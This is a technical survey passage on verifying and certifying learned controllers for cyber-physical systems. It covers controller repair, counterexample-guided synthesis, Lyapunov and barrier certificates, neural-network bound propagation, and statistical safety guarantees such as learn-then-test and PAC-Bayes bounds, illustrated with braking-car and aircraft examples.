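In *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) list a component's behaviour as a table of inputs and outputs and model how each entry affects the result of the run. They then search for a changed table that would have satisfied the property. The changes identify which behaviours caused the failure and provide the repair. The guarantee covers only the analysed failure, so other starting conditions could still lead to violations.

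*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) repairs a controller for a whole set of starting states. Its method, ReachECO, works with controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and give one command in each. For each step, a verifier calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach and may contain some it never would. If the set includes an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for a different command that would keep the system safe.

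Sometimes a repair has to change an earlier command because no command in the current state can keep the system safe. At 20 m/s on a wet road, the braking car from the earlier example needs 42 m to stop with 2 m to spare. If it hasn't slowed by 41 m from the obstacle, no command can preserve that margin. With ten commands a second, the car covers 2 m between commands, so the repair has to change the command given at 43 m. ReachECO likewise goes back one step at a time until it finds a command from which the system can stay safe. It can record states from which no command works, so that later searches avoid them.

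Two failures may require different commands in the same cell. A solver then looks for one set of commands that fixes all the failures found so far, preferring commands close to the originals. If it finds none, ReachECO goes back further. The new commands go into a small table that overrides the controller only in the repaired cells. After each repair, the verifier rechecks from the first step the change could affect. The process ends with a controller that the verifier has proved safe, either for a fixed number of steps or indefinitely, or with the answer "unknown".

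Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise controllers with ReachECO, and the verifier proved all five safe indefinitely from the chosen starting states. When ReachECO was given in advance the states that made a collision unavoidable, repair and verification took about two seconds and changed the command in 8% of cells. Retraining similar controllers on the failures, with the same information, also led to a proof, but it took 25 seconds and changed 97% of cells. Without that information, and with full braking as the only replacement command, ReachECO took 19 seconds and changed 13% of cells. Kresse and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinary neural networks using only the definition of a collision, and none was safe in every simulated run.

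In another test, a simulated car had no unsafe runs in 1,000 samples, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed the commands in 39 cells, and the verifier could then prove the controller safe. The sampled runs had almost never visited some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the repair removed rare failures that sampling had missed or changed harmless commands because the verifier overestimated where the car could go.

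The method needs equations for the system's motion, and the experiments used systems with only a few state variables. TaxiNet's network takes camera images as input, so repairing it in this way would also require a model of every image the camera might capture.

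## Training weights with a verifier in the loop

ReachECO overrides individual commands and leaves the rest of the controller unchanged. A verifier can also be used during training to search for suitable weights. If the search succeeds, it produces weights and a proof that they satisfy the property in every scenario of the environment model.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, alternates between a learner and a verifier:

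1. The learner proposes weights that satisfy the property in every scenario on a list. The list starts with a few samples, or with nothing.
2. The verifier tries to prove the property for the whole environment model.
3. If the proof succeeds, the loop ends with those weights.
4. If the verifier finds a counterexample, it adds this to the list and the learner tries again.

Retraining on a falsifier's failures follows the same pattern, but without the proof in step 3.

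Suppose the learner for the braking car starts with the accurate model, w = 1. The verifier refutes it with a counterexample, a braking deceleration of 5 m/s². The learner computes from this that w can be at most 0.952 and proposes w = 0.95. The gap is now 2.1 m on the wettest road and 17.1 m on the driest. Both are within the limits, and the gap on every other road falls between them, which proves the property.

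The same loop can prove that no w works. If the environment model includes the slick road, one counterexample from that road and one from the dry road together rule out every w, so the learner can stop.

The loop may never end, even when good weights exist. On the original roads, w = 1 fails whenever the deceleration is below 5.26 m/s². Suppose the verifier always returns the deceleration halfway between 5 and the point where failures stop, and the learner always makes the smallest change that passes the list of counterexamples. The next proposals for w are 0.976, 0.964 and 0.958. They approach 0.952 without reaching it, so the verifier always finds another failure. If the learner has to pass each counterexample with 10 cm to spare, the loop ends after four counterexamples.

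With a neural network, the loop can also get stuck because gradient descent doesn't find weights that pass everything on the list, or because the verifier runs out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample.

### Checking a property one step at a time

A single formula gives the result of the braking car's whole run. Most closed loops have no such formula, and an "always" property may cover an infinite run. Verifiers therefore search for conditions on individual states or single steps that together imply the property for the whole run.

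A reachable set contains every state a system could be in at a given time. In a made-up example, an aircraft is x metres to the right of the centreline, or to the left if x is negative, and its controller halves x at each step. If x starts between −1.5 and 1.5, it is between −0.75 and 0.75 after one step. This new set lies inside the old one, so the aircraft can never leave the old one, and computing a single step proves that it always stays within 1.5 m of the centreline. Without such a nested pair, the verifier has to compute a set for every step and compare each with the limits, which proves the property only up to the last step computed.

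A Lyapunov function, V, assigns a number to each state. The number is zero at the state where the system should settle, positive everywhere else, and lower after each step. For the aircraft, V = x² works because halving the offset cuts V to a quarter. If g(x) is the state that follows x, the condition is

*V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x), for some κ between 0 and 1.*

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the verifier, explains how to check this condition on a box of states. V may fall while the system leaves the box, and nothing is known about what happens outside. The check therefore uses a level ρ and requires every state x in the box to meet at least one of two conditions: V(x) is at least ρ, or V falls by enough and g(x) is still in the box. A system that starts in the box with V below ρ then stays there and settles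 at the target. The size of this starting region, called the certified region, is a common measure of how much a proof covers.

A barrier function, h, is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The usual condition limits how fast it can fall:

*dh/dt ≥ −α · h, for some α > 0.*

h is allowed to fall quickly while it is large but not to fall at all once it reaches zero, so the system never becomes unsafe. For the braking car on a wet road, one choice is h = D − 2 − v²/10, where D is the distance to the obstacle in metres and v is the speed in m/s. This is how many metres the car would have to spare if it braked fully from now. At 20 m/s, h reaches zero 42 m from the obstacle. Full braking from there keeps h at zero on a wet road and raises it on a drier one.

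Designers rarely know a suitable V in advance, so the learner often trains one network as the controller and another as V. The proof depends only on whether V meets the conditions, not on how it was found. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, train both networks in a CEGIS loop. Their program uses fast searches to find states that violate the conditions and retrains the networks until the searches find no more. It then calls dReal, a solver that divides the region into smaller and smaller boxes and tries to prove the conditions on each. If dReal can't prove them on a box, the program samples states around it and adds those that violate the conditions to the training set. The algorithm sets no limit on the number of rounds.

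Close to the target, V and its rate of change are both nearly zero. The solver's bounds there always include zero, so the proof fails whatever the weights are. Hu and colleagues exclude a small ball around the target from the solver's check and analyse it separately, using the fact that the system is almost linear there. This analysis needs an upper limit on how sharply the system's equations curve inside the ball. They estimate that limit as the largest value among sampled states, which could be lower than the true maximum, so the otherwise formal proof has a small gap.

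### Bounding a network by hand

To check these conditions for a neural network, a verifier needs bounds on the network's output over a whole box of inputs. Suppose the aircraft's controller is a network with two neurons. Each neuron applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The steering correction u and the next offset are

*u = c · ReLU(x) − c · ReLU(−x), next offset = x − u.*

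With c = 0.5, this network removes half of the offset. At x = 1, for example, the first neuron outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so u is 0.5.

The simplest way to bound the output is to pass an interval through the network one operation at a time:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 1.5 |
| ReLU(−x) | 0 | 1.5 |
| u | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| next offset, x − u | −2.25 | 2.25 |

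These bounds are all valid, but the last interval is three times as wide as the true range, −0.75 to 0.75. An offset of 2.25 m would require both x = 1.5 and u = −0.75, meaning an aircraft on the far right steers as if it were on the far left. Interval arithmetic allows this because it doesn't track how u depends on x. The aircraft does stay within 1.5 m, but these bounds are too loose to prove it.

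Splitting the input region helps. If x is between 0 and 1.5, the second neuron outputs zero and u is between 0 and 0.75, so the next offset is between −0.75 and 1.5. The other half is a mirror image. Neither half exceeds 1.5 m, which completes the proof. More pieces give tighter bounds:

| Equal pieces | Bound on the size of the next offset |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 m |
| 2 | 1.5 m |
| 4 | 1.125 m |
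| 8 | 0.94 m |
| True value | 0.75 m |

Alpha-beta-CROWN gets tighter bounds from each piece by keeping x in the formula. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For x between −1.5 and 1.5, ReLU(x) is at least x, and ReLU(−x) is at most 0.75 − 0.5x. Substituting these gives

*next offset ≤ x − 0.5x + 0.5 · (0.75 − 0.5x) = 0.25x + 0.375 ≤ 0.75,*

which is exact without any splitting. The lower line for ReLU(x) could have had any slope between 0 and 1, and a slope of 0 would have given a bound of 1.5 m. The verifier can adjust these slopes to tighten the result.

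In a typical run described in Li and colleagues' tutorial, the verifier first uses gradient steps to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes bounds over the whole box, then keeps splitting the parts it has not yet proved. It can process tens of thousands of these parts at once on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

### Putting the bound in the loss

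CEGIS trains on individual states, whereas certified training trains on the verifier's bounds. This is possible because the bounds come from ordinary arithmetic on the weights, so a program can compute how each weight affects them. If the property requires F(x) > 0, the designer divides the region into boxes and uses the loss

*L(θ) = average over boxes of max(0, −lower bound of F on the box).*

Once every lower bound is above zero, the property holds throughout the region.

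The type of bound affects which weights the training chooses. Suppose the aircraft must get from anywhere within 1.5 m of the centreline to within 0.4 m in one step. Any c between about 0.73 and 1.27 achieves this. The table shows the largest possible next offset for four values of c, with each bound computed on the whole region.

| c | True value | Interval bound | Best straight-line bound |
|---|---|---|---|
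| 0 | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 0.5 | 0.75 m | 2.25 m | 0.75 m |
| 0.67 | 0.5 m | 2.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 1 | 0 m | 3 m | 0.75 m |

The interval bound grows with c, so training on it would push c to zero and the aircraft would never steer. The straight-line bound is lowest at c = 0.67, so training would stop there, with the aircraft still up to 0.5 m out. If the designer splits the region at the centreline, only one neuron is active in each half, so the straight-line bound is exact. Training can then raise c to 0.73 and meet the requirement.

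Li and colleagues' tutorial recommends splitting during training for the same reason. If the lower bound on a box stays negative, the program replaces the box with smaller ones. It can also add a loss on counterexamples. According to the tutorial, CEGIS alone usually needs specially designed starting weights and may produce a network that is hard to verify. For a model of a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, certified training produced a network that was five times faster to verify than one trained with CEGIS. The tutorial doesn't give the running times or network sizes behind this figure, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the advantage would be on other systems.

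### Training for tight reachable sets

A designer can also train a network so that a fast, loose verifier is enough. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, compute bounds on the reachable sets at every training step, without splitting. Their loss penalises sets that are far from the goal, overlap an obstacle or have a large volume.

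The method was tested on a simulated wheeled vehicle that had to pass two obstacles and reach a goal in 24 steps. A linear controller avoided the obstacles in every sampled run, but its bounds overlapped one of them, so they did not prove it safe. With a neural network of three small layers, both the sampled runs and the bounds avoided the obstacles. In another test, one network was trained with a strong penalty on volume and another with a weak penalty. The two vehicles took almost the same paths, but the bounds were much tighter for the first. A network can therefore become easier to verify with little change in its behaviour.

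Training also penalized changes between successive sets, to help keep the vehicle near its goal. After 16,400 rounds of training, the set for step 23 lay inside the set for step 22, which proves that the vehicle never leaves the step-22 set. That set was about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, while the goal was a square with sides of 1 unit, so the proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal but not that it stays inside it.

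Because the loss is a weighted sum, none of these penalties guarantees the property. A final check of the sets provides the proof, and Chaudhury and colleagues acknowledge that some trained networks may fail that check.

Reachable sets are harder to compute when a machine moves continuously but its controller acts only at discrete times. For this case, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) represents each set by a simple formula plus an interval that covers the formula's error. Using the same representation for both the physics and the network keeps track of how the variables depend on one another. For a quadrotor, this gave much tighter sets than a tool based on plain intervals, whose bounds became infinite in up to 95% of trials.

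The training loss combines ordinary prediction or tracking error with a penalty on the total width of the reachable sets. Early in training, the sets can be so large that the penalty is useless, so training begins with one-step predictions and gradually lengthens them. On 1,000 random starting sets each, models trained this way for a quadrotor and for a robot pushing a T-shaped block had much tighter reachable sets than ordinary models but were slightly less accurate. The penalty isn't specific to any particular property, so the planner has to keep the sets away from obstacles when it uses the models.

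Computed sets that are tight over a short run can be loose over a long one. For the quadrotor's controller, the computed sets typically had 1.9 times the volume of the range covered by sampled runs. When the runs were five times as long, the ratio rose to 18.6, excluding the 42% of runs with infinite bounds. Splitting the starting set into eight parts lowered the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite bounds to 24%.

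### Training first and proving afterwards

Verification can take much longer than training, so some designers train against a fast search for violations and call the verifier only at the end. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) does this for a pendulum that a motor of limited strength holds upright against an unknown disturbance of up to a tenth of the motor's maximum torque. The goal was to prove that the pendulum stays inside a region under any such disturbance, and that its total movement is limited in proportion to the total disturbance.

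Their program trains the controller together with a certificate similar to a Lyapunov function. In each round, it samples states and disturbances, uses gradient steps to move some towards the worst violations, and trains on both the moved and unmoved samples. The loss also rewards a larger region. After training, the weights stay fixed while alpha-beta-CROWN tests regions of different sizes to find the largest one it can prove. If a proof fails, the program tries a smaller region, whereas CEGIS would change the weights.

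| Method | Certified area (rad × rad/s) | Training | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method based on matrix inequalities | 0.16 | none | 2 seconds |
| Same controller and certificate, checked with alpha-beta-CROWN | 8.2 | none | 9 minutes |
| Trained certificate, original controller | 10.8 | 3 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Trained certificate and controller | 12.5 | 6 minutes | 26 minutes |

The final region is 78 times as large as the older method's, mostly because of the new verifier. Without any training, the new verifier proved a region 51 times as large as the older method's, and training then enlarged that region by 52%. Training the controller as well as the certificate accounts for only the last 16%.

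The limit on movement is also weak. It allows the root-mean-square size of the state, which combines radians and radians per second, to be 100 times that of the disturbance in newton-metres. At the largest disturbance of 0.075 newton-metres, the limit is 7.5, while half a turn is only about 3.1 radians. The proof that the pendulum stays inside the region is more useful.

Junnarkar and colleagues also proved stability for a motor whose torque could differ from the command by up to 25%. The certified area was 8.1. Training took 19 minutes and the proof took 96 minutes. At 96 minutes per proof, a search over training settings that trains 250 models would need 400 hours to verify them all, so a designer would probably verify only the best few.

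### Failed proofs and false properties

When a bound crosses a limit, the property may be false or the bound may be loose. With c = 0.5, the invented aircraft always stays within the 1.5 m limit, but the unsplit interval bound is 2.25 m. With c = −0.1, the controller steers the wrong way, and an aircraft at 1.5 m moves to 1.65 m. The interval calculation fails to prove the property in both cases, but only the second has a counterexample.

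Running the system from a suspicious state can confirm a counterexample but can't rule one out. Junnarkar and colleagues searched a region with an area of 13.1 and found no violations, but the verifier could prove the property for only 12.5 of it. They attribute the difference to loose bounds, which is plausible because the two areas were about equal before training made the certificate more complicated. Still, nobody has shown that the property holds in the remaining 5%.

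The right response to a failed proof depends on its cause. If the property is false, the weights have to change. If the bounds are loose, the designer can split the region further, use a tighter verifier or train for tighter bounds, as Chaudhury and colleagues did. Treating every failed proof as a counterexample could make a good controller worse, because training would try to correct states where nothing was wrong. Hu and colleagues avoid this by testing each sampled state before adding it to the training set. But if none of the sampled states violates the property, the learner gets no new information from the failed proof.

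Comparing a verifier's bounds with sampled runs shows how loose the bounds could be. Sampled runs usually cover less than the true range, while sound bounds always contain it. For a simulated swarm of six quadrotors, Shen and Chou's position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range covered by 100,000 sampled runs, so they are at most 37% wider than the true range on average.

### The size of current proofs

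The table gives the scale of the systems for which these projects trained a network and then obtained a proof.

| Source | System | State variables | Neurons in hidden layers | What the bounds prove | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junnarkar and colleagues | Pendulum with a disturbance | 4, including 2 in the controller | 8 in the controller; 128 and 128 in the certificate | Stays in a region of area 12.5, with limited movement | 32 minutes |
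| Junnarkar and colleagues | Pendulum with uncertain torque | 4, including 2 in the controller | 8 in the controller; 32 and 32 in the certificate | Stable in a region of area 8.1 | 115 minutes |
| Chaudhury and colleagues | Wheeled vehicle | 3 | 16, 32 and 16 | Avoids two obstacles for 24 steps from a small starting box | not given |
| Chaudhury and colleagues | Simplified quadrotor | 6 | 24, 48 and 24 | Avoids two obstacles for 20 steps from a starting cube with sides of 1 unit | not given |

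The two controllers from Chaudhury and colleagues have about 1,200 and 2,600 weights. They report a training time only for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system. Training took 45 seconds, compared with 188 seconds for an earlier method that estimated gradients numerically.

Shen and Chou computed reachable sets for the quadrotor swarm, which has 72 state variables, in about 0.2 seconds. This shows that a single pass of bounds can handle many variables, but not that certified training works at that size, because they analyzed a fixed system over two simulated seconds. Splitting is harder to scale, since halving the range of every variable once gives 16 boxes for four variables, 4,096 for twelve and about 5 × 10²¹ for 72. Verifiers avoid much of this by splitting only the boxes that need it, along the variables that matter most. Even so, in Shen and Chou's study, the bounds for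 a 40-variable robot arm were still noticeably loose after 512 splits.

All these proofs also need equations for how the machine moves. Hu and colleagues estimate the equations from measurements, but the designer has to supply a list of functions that includes every term in the true equations. For noisy data, they require the proof to hold for every model consistent with the measurements. Shen and Chou can use a neural network as the model of the machine. The guarantee then covers the network's predictions, and it extends to the real machine only if the designer adds a bound on the prediction error.

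Camera input is rare because a verifier would need a formula for the image the camera records in each state. Alpha-beta-CROWN can handle the convolutional layers common in image networks, so the type of network isn't the main obstacle. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) avoids modelling images when it analyses an aircraft that taxis by camera. It assumes that the estimated position and heading differ from the true values by no more than fixed limits. It then calculates how close the aircraft could come to failure from each starting state if the errors were always as harmful as possible.

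The error limits do the same job as a perception contract. The method analyses fixed controllers and doesn't train weights, but Lin and colleagues propose repeating the analysis for different controller settings and choosing the settings that give the largest safety margin or the largest set of safe starting states. A designer could then use a worst-case guarantee as the score in a search over settings, without changing the network that processes the images.

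## Statistical guarantees for a selected model

When a verifier can't handle a network, a designer can still simulate the system with it and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. The calculation must account for how she chose the network, because choosing the one with the best score tends to favor networks that scored well partly by luck.

### Why the best score overstates safety

Suppose a search produces 20 networks, each with a true failure rate of 12%, and the designer can tolerate at most 10%. She runs each network in its own 500 random scenarios. A network fails 60 times on average, but the counts vary by chance, and the best of the 20 will typically have about 47 failures, or 9.4%. In about 86% of such searches, at least one network has a measured failure rate of 10% or lower, although none is safe enough. If she ran the winner in 500 new scenarios, she should expect about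 60 failures.

Picking the network with the lowest score causes selection bias. Each score combines a network's true failure rate with luck, so this choice favours networks that were lucky in testing. The bias grows with the number of candidates and shrinks as each one is tested on more scenarios. It also matters less when one candidate is much better than the rest, because that candidate would probably be picked anyway.

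Testing the selected model on new scenarios removes the selection bias. But if the model fails, the designer has used up those scenarios and learned nothing about the other candidates.

### Learn-then-test

Learn-then-test presumes that every candidate is unsafe until the data show otherwise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed it to choose settings for a trained model, such as how confident an image classifier must be before it reports an object. The same procedure can select a model by a system-level property:

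1. Fix a list of K candidates, the tolerated failure rate δ and the error probability η, which is the acceptable chance of approving any unsafe candidate.
2. Draw n calibration scenarios independently from the environment model. Neither training nor the search may have used them.
3. Run every candidate in all n scenarios and count its failures, F.
4. Convert each count into a p-value, and approve the candidates whose p-values are low enough.
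5. Choose any approved candidate, or none if there aren't any.

The p-value is an upper limit on how likely a candidate with a true failure rate above δ would be to fail so rarely. A simple formula for it comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963:

*p = exp( −2n · (δ − F/n)² ) if F/n is below δ, and p = 1 otherwise.*

For example, a candidate might be tested on 500 scenarios, with a tolerated failure rate of 10% and an error probability of 5%. If it fails 22 times, its observed failure rate is 4.4%, which is 0.056 below the limit. Its p-value is exp(−1,000 × 0.056²), or about 0.043, so it passes. With 23 failures the p-value would be 0.054, so the candidate would not pass.

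Testing 20 candidates makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by chance. If all 20 were unsafe and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the error probability by the number of candidates, so each p-value must be at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. A candidate then passes only if it fails at most 11 of the 500 scenarios. Each unsafe candidate has at most a 0.25% chance of passing, so the chance that any of them passes is at most 5%. This limit holds even if the candidates' results are correlated, so all 20 can be tested on the same scenarios.

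With at least 95% probability, every approved candidate therefore has a true failure rate of at most 10%. This guarantee covers the whole approved list, so it holds however the designer chooses from it, even if she picks the network that gave the smoothest ride in the same 500 runs.

Hoeffding's formula is cautious because it works for any score between 0 and 1. When each run simply passes or fails, the designer can calculate the p-value exactly from the binomial distribution, which allows many more failures:

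| Method | Failures allowed in 500, one candidate | Failures allowed in 500, each of 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 22 | 11 |
| Exact binomial | 38 | 31 |

The difference can determine whether a good network passes. A network with a true failure rate of 3% would pass Hoeffding's test 97% of the time if tested alone, but only 18% of the time if tested as one of 20. With the exact calculation, it would almost always pass.

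For rare failures, the number of test scenarios needed depends far more on the formula used than on the number of candidate networks. Showing that one network fails in at most 0.1% of scenarios takes about 1.5 million scenarios without a failure using Hoeffding's formula, but only 2,995 using the exact calculation. Testing 20 networks raises the exact figure to 5,989 scenarios per network, and testing a million would raise it to only about 16,800.

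Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed sequence testing, which avoids dividing the error probability. The designer ranks the candidates before looking at the calibration results, perhaps by their scores in the search. She tests them in that order, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first one that doesn't pass. She can approve an unsafe candidate only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

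The order of testing can determine which candidates pass. If the first four candidates have 15, 20, 31 and 9 failures, the first two pass Hoeffding's test and testing stops at the third, so the fourth is never tested even though it has the fewest failures. With the Bonferroni correction for 20 candidates, only the fourth of these would pass.

### Testing separately trained networks

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) covers only settings that a designer applies after training, such as decision thresholds and numerical precision. The monograph has this limit because even one full training run of a large model is a major investment, whereas a designer can try many post-training settings on a single trained model. The statistical methods do not require the limit. *Conformal Calibration* (Simeone, Park and Zecchin,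 2025) also concentrates on settings that can change after training, but notes that the techniques apply to learning rates and training schedules too.

The monograph's first two worked examples compare separately trained models. In one, Farzaneh and Simeone fitted 12 image classifiers and wanted an error rate of at most 20%. Over 100 random splits of the data, choosing the classifier with the best score missed this target in 53% of runs, while learn-then-test missed it in 3%. In the other, they chose among 256 programs that allocate a wireless network's capacity, with average delay limited to 10 ms. Choosing by score exceeded the limit in 66% of runs, and learn-then-test never did.

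The classifier result is hard to interpret. Both methods looked for the classifier with the lowest error rate, and learn-then-test only added the condition that it pass the test. According to this description, learn-then-test must choose the same classifier as the ordinary method or none at all, so its advantage would have to come from runs in which it approved nothing. In the one run that Farzaneh and Simeone report in detail, both methods would have chosen the same classifier, with an error rate of about 16%.

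To apply the test to separately trained networks, a designer has to freeze the weights of every network on the list before calibration. The guarantee covers those weights and not the training settings, since retraining with another seed produces a different network. Every network that is tested on the calibration scenarios counts towards K, including any she later discards. She can narrow 250 networks down to 20 beforehand, but only with other scenarios. She also can't use the calibration scenarios to find counterexamples for retraining or to decide when to stop training.

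Each network also needs its own simulations, because in a closed loop its outputs change the images it receives next. Classifiers, by contrast, can all be tested on the same set of labelled images. Testing 20 networks in 500 scenarios takes 10,000 simulations, or about 44 hours at 16 seconds each. Each simulation counts as one sample, however many images it contains, because those images are not independent. Scenarios from Halton sampling or a falsifier can't be used for calibration because they are not independent draws from the environment model.

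If no network passes, the designer may train more networks and try again. The new networks need new calibration scenarios, and each further attempt adds to the chance of approving an unsafe network. With five independent attempts at 5% each, that chance can reach 23%. She could instead allow 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

### Stopping the test early

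A fixed test of 500 scenarios uses more simulations than it needs when a network is clearly safe or unsafe. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a version of the test that works like a series of bets that the network is safe, and the designer can stop it at any time.

With a tolerated failure rate of 10%, the designer could start with a stake of 1, multiply it by 1.05 after every pass and multiply it by 0.55 after every failure. The average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1 if the network fails exactly 10% of the time, and less than 1 if it fails more often. In either case, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long she continues testing. She can therefore approve a single network at 5% error probability as soon as the stake reaches 20.

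For 20 networks, the Bonferroni correction raises the target to 400. A network reaches this target after 123 passes in a row, and needs about 12 more passes for each failure. A network that fails 1% of the time would typically reach the target in about 140 runs.

A faster, less accurate simulator can save more time. The designer estimates the failure rate from many fast runs, then corrects the estimate using the differences between the two simulators in a few scenarios run in both. Farzaneh and Simeone tested this kind of correction with 20 wireless schedulers. After 80 accurate evaluations, they had approved 94% of the safe schedulers, compared with 59% with accurate evaluations alone. However, they produced the less accurate evaluations by slightly altering the true results, so a real fast simulator might help less.

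### Training on a guarantee

Learn-then-test requires scenarios that training has not used. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, obtain a guarantee from the training scenarios themselves. They use PAC-Bayes theory, a part of statistical learning theory whose first three letters stand for "probably approximately correct". Their bound is

*C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √( [ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/η) ] / (2N) ).*

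The symbols mean the following:

- P is a probability distribution over the model's weights. The robot uses weights drawn at random from P.
- C(P) is the true average cost over new scenarios and random draws of the weights. Each run costs between 0 and 1. If a failure costs 1 and a success costs 0, C(P) is the failure rate.
- Ĉ(P) is the average cost in the N training scenarios.
- P₀, the prior, is a distribution over the weights that the designer chose before seeing those scenarios.
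- KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(P/P₀) over weights drawn from P. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as P concentrates on weights that were unlikely under P₀.
- η is again the error probability, here the chance of drawing a set of training scenarios for which the bound is wrong.

The bound remains valid when the designer uses the training scenarios to choose P, but it increases with the divergence of P from P₀. Suppose she has 50 control policies, 1,000 scenarios and an error probability of 1%, and P₀ gives every policy the same probability. If she leaves P equal to P₀, the square-root term adds 6.6 percentage points to the training failure rate. If she puts all the probability on one policy, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9, and the term adds 8.0 points.

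An ordinary continuous prior over a neural network's weights gives any exact set of weights a probability of zero. If P put all its probability on one set, the divergence would be infinite and the bound useless, so the policy has to stay at least slightly random.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over random draws of weights from P. If 5% of the draws make the robot crash every time and the rest never do, the average failure rate is 5%, but a manufacturer who draws one set of weights and installs it permanently has a 5% chance of shipping a robot that always crashes. Majumdar and colleagues leave guarantees for fixed policies to future work, but a designer can fix one set of weights and test it on calibration scenarios.

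### Minimising the bound

The right-hand side of the bound contains only quantities that the designer can calculate or estimate, so she can use it as a training loss. For a neural network, Majumdar and colleagues give each weight a normal distribution and train the means and variances:

1. Draw one set of weights from the current P.
2. Simulate the robot with those weights in the training scenarios.
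3. Add the square-root term to the average cost.
4. Adjust the means and variances to reduce the total, then repeat.
5. After training, draw many sets of weights from the final P to estimate its training cost, and calculate the guarantee.

Because a pass/fail cost has no useful gradient, they trained on smoother substitutes, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, but calculated the guarantee from actual collisions. They used a tighter form of the bound for the final guarantee. For a finite list of policies, they used convex optimisation to find the best probabilities to assign to them.

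The divergence can become large when a network has many weights. If P and P₀ have the same variances, moving the mean of one weight by one standard deviation adds 0.5 to the divergence, so moving 1,000 weights this far adds 500. With 2,000 scenarios and an error probability of 1%, the square root would then put the bound 36 percentage points above the training failure rate.

The table shows the main results, all with guarantees at 99% confidence:

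| Task and policy | Training scenarios | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot avoiding obstacles, 50 steering rules | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| The same robot and rules | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| The same robot and rules | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| The same robot, 10 adjustable weights | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Robot arm grasping objects, neural network | 2,000 objects | 70.6% | 82.0% |
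| Drone avoiding obstacles, 100 steering rules | 1,000 | 88.6% | 18 of 20 trials |

For the ground robot, training on more scenarios mainly improved the guarantee and hardly changed the success rate measured in 100,000 new simulated environments. The grasping policy was the only neural network, and Majumdar and colleagues trained only its last three layers, on top of an image network pretrained by others. When they trained the same network without the square-root term, it succeeded on about 78% of the 1,000 test objects, compared with 82.0% for the policy trained on the bound.

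The drone's guarantee applies to environments like the simulated ones used in training. The 20 real flights are separate evidence that the policy works outside the simulator, but with 18 successes, the true success rate could be as low as 72%, at 95% confidence. The drone also carried no obstacle sensor. A motion-tracking system located the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured.

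Failure rates of around 10% would be far too high for most safety requirements, and more training cannot remove the part of the bound that comes from limited data. With 1,000 scenarios, no training failures and P equal to P₀, even the tighter form of the bound guarantees only a failure rate below about 0.9%.

### When the algorithm returns no solution

Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced Seldonian algorithms, which have a built-in safety test, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). The user specifies a limit on undesirable behaviour and an acceptable probability of breaking it. The algorithm uses part of its data to find a candidate likely to pass the safety test, and the rest to run the test. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found". Thomas and colleagues applied the method to predicting students' grades with limits on unfairness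 between men and women, and to adjusting insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients.

For a pass/fail property, the safety test can be the same as learn-then-test with one candidate. In the earlier example, under Hoeffding's formula, that candidate could fail 22 times and still pass the test, compared with 11 times for each of 20 candidates. But if it did not pass, there would be no second candidate to fall back on, and the system would need something else to run, such as its existing controller.

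A search can report "no solution found" even when a safe model exists. A network with a true failure rate of 5%, half the tolerated rate, would pass Hoeffding's test on 500 scenarios only 31% of the time, but would pass more than 99% of the time with the exact binomial calculation. A proof that no model works, such as the one for the braking car on dry and slick roads, is a much stronger result.

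The 5% error probability applies to all attempts, including those that return no network. If a training method produces only unsafe networks, the test approves at most 5% of them, but every network it approves is unsafe. The share of unsafe networks among those approved can therefore be far higher than 5%.

### Properties with no time limit

All these tests need finite runs. A requirement such as "always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline" applies indefinitely unless the designer sets a time limit, as Fremont and colleagues did by ending their TaxiNet runs after 30 seconds.

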